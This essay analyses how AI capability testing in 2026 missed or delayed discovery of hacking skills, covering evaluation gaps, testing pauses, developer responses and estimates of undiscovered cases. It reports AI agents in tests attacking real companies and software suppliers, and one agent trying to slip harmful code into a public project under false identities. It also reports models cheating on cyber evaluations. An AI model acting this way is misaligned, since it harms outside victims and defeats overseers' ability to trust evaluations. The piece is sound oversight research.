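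Outsiders can't settle the question. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although Redwood Research's web version of the investigation gives a starting date of 26 June. Both periods leave out the first messages in May. METR has since called for investigators to have enough access to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and determine whether it emerged suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

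OpenAI also used the incident to design a new test of what models are inclined to do. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after these targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But a model that passes a test based on an earlier incident can still misbehave in a different setting. On 28 September, AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

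### Known skills, wrong targets

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed records of more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency dates the tests back to April. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, so the oldest had gone unreported for 91 to 120 days, though the company may have found it somewhat before then.

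According to Reuters, Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment run by an outside company. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* describes one case in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched that of a fictional target. The testers had asked the model to break into the fictional target, but it broke into the real company instead.

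An OpenAI model made almost the same mistake. In August, OpenAI (2026) described a test by the security company Irregular in which the model was told it had no internet access. It did have access, and it attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI says the model appeared to exploit a basic weakness and that the incident involved no sophisticated escape. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to faulty controls on internet access and says models mainly believed they were in a simulation.

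These incidents show that one mistake at a shared testing company can affect several developers at once, much as a shared fault can make several tests miss the same capability. I would not classify the incidents themselves as cases where a test missed a capability or where a capability emerged between rounds.

The case at AISI is less clear. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert harmful code into a public software project, using false identities to win approval, but a human reviewer refused it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

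AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had a warning, because on 21 July, four days before the exercise began, it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI calls the behaviour new but is auditing past tests for similar cases that nobody noticed, which could help to show whether it emerged recently or had been there all along. Nine of the ten problem runs involved Mythos 5, which behaved this way in 21 per cent of its 43 runs. If an earlier model had done so equally often, 20 comparable runs would have had a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one example. Finding no cases in the audit would therefore be fairly good evidence that the behaviour was new, provided the old runs were equally difficult and had the same internet access. However,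 the 99 per cent figure depends on the runs being independent, and some agents in July reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

### A test that lasted one attempt

AISI's experience with Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, is closer to a real case of a test missing a capability. By May, the best models were near the limit of AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, the older 32-step simulation, in three of ten attempts. AISI then needed a harder test, and Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. A model solved it the first time AISI used it.

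CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reports that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test, the newer model in just over five hours. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* puts the cost at about $50 in tokens and says that AISI had planned to use the test for several months. Like The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no human defenders, so again the results may not carry over to well-defended targets. But AISI describes its findings as a floor and thinks the models' abilities probably exceed them.

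GPT-6 Astra had been public for 89 days when AISI announced the result. AISI had tested the model before release, but without a test this hard it could not have seen the full extent of the model's abilities. The earlier round missed this level of skill if the version released in September could already solve Zero Energy, but the skill could have emerged later if OpenAI had improved the model in the meantime. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, so the result didn't change that rating, but it gave late evidence of how capable the model was beyond that threshold.

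Part of the problem is that models improve while the test is being built. AISI estimated in February that the frontier was doubling every 4.7 months, so it would more than double during five months of construction. A test twice as hard as anything models could do when work began would be within their reach by the time it was ready.

### When testing stops

Incidents can also delay discovery by interrupting tests. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones briefly, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 31 August, one day before launching Claude Mythos 5.1, it announced that the external tests had resumed. If they had only just resumed, outsiders had little time to test that model's hacking skills before launch.

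AISI stopped all related evaluations on 28 July and cut its staff's access to the most capable models. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and began to ease the pause only in late September, about two months later. If hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by about a third in two months. The paused tests were the kind most likely to reveal a severe capability, though AISI did other work during the pause, including its simulations with Astra.

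AISI also lacked access to some new models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before release, and cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold the models they launched on 22 September until American authorities had tested them. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes an October Telegraph report that Washington had dropped this request. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that a British minister confirmed the same month that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For the September models, the lack of access alone could have caused a gap, even if AISI had never paused anything.

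Testers want tighter control of internet access when the tests resume, but real attackers have the internet, and Irregular warns that scenarios lose realism without it. An agent that can't download its usual tools may fail for the same sort of reason that Heron did in March, so safer rounds could have a higher miss rate. AISI is building finer network controls to limit where agents can go while keeping the tests realistic. It could measure any drop in agents' performance by running the same harmless tasks under the old and new conditions.

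### What developers do with outside findings

Early discovery helps only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and specialist organisations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors identified 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 211 pointed to a possible safety hazard. They classed 179 of these as significant risks, and for 154 of those (86 per cent) they found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate.

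The 86 per cent is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, and the true share could be much lower. The study counted a measure, such as a model change or a new safeguard, as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem would therefore count as not having responded. The study also found little evidence of government action, with some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

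After the summer's incidents, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses and new safeguards within weeks. They may take a real break-in more seriously than a test result. An incident with a victim is also harder to keep quiet, and Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI admitted its part. If companies' visible responses come mainly after incidents, finding a capability early through testing may gain less time than the detection lag suggests.

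### The cases nobody has found

These cases can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because they don't include capabilities that nobody has discovered. Suppose the public record contained ten capabilities that testing rounds had missed. The true total would be about 11 if people eventually discover nine in ten misses, but 100 if they discover only one in ten. Calculating the rate would also require the number of capable models that the rounds caught.

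The cases all involve hacking, which is relatively easy to discover because it leaves traces in network logs and sometimes has victims who complain. A model's ability to help somebody design a pathogen would leave no such evidence until somebody used it. Developers that search harder will also appear to have more problems. Anthropic found its three incidents because it reviewed 141,000 runs, and a company that never looked would have had none to report. Three in 141,000 is the share of runs in which reviewers found a particular kind of accident, not a miss rate, and many of the other runs may have had no route to the internet.

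The lags in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because a capability that will take two years to discover can't yet appear in a record of 2026. In Bova and colleagues' model, the average lag similarly falls when testers stop finding the late cases.

Better reporting would remove some of this bias. In October, Reuters reported that the new American AI task force had said developers must report security incidents with their models. This could reveal cases that companies have kept private.

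To estimate how many incidents in old logs remain undiscovered, two teams could search the same logs separately. If one found three incidents and the other four, with two in common, a standard estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The teams would have found five, leaving about one undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if both teams used the same search software and missed the same incidents. It also could not include a capability that no test had drawn out and no model had used, because that capability would have left no trace in the logs.
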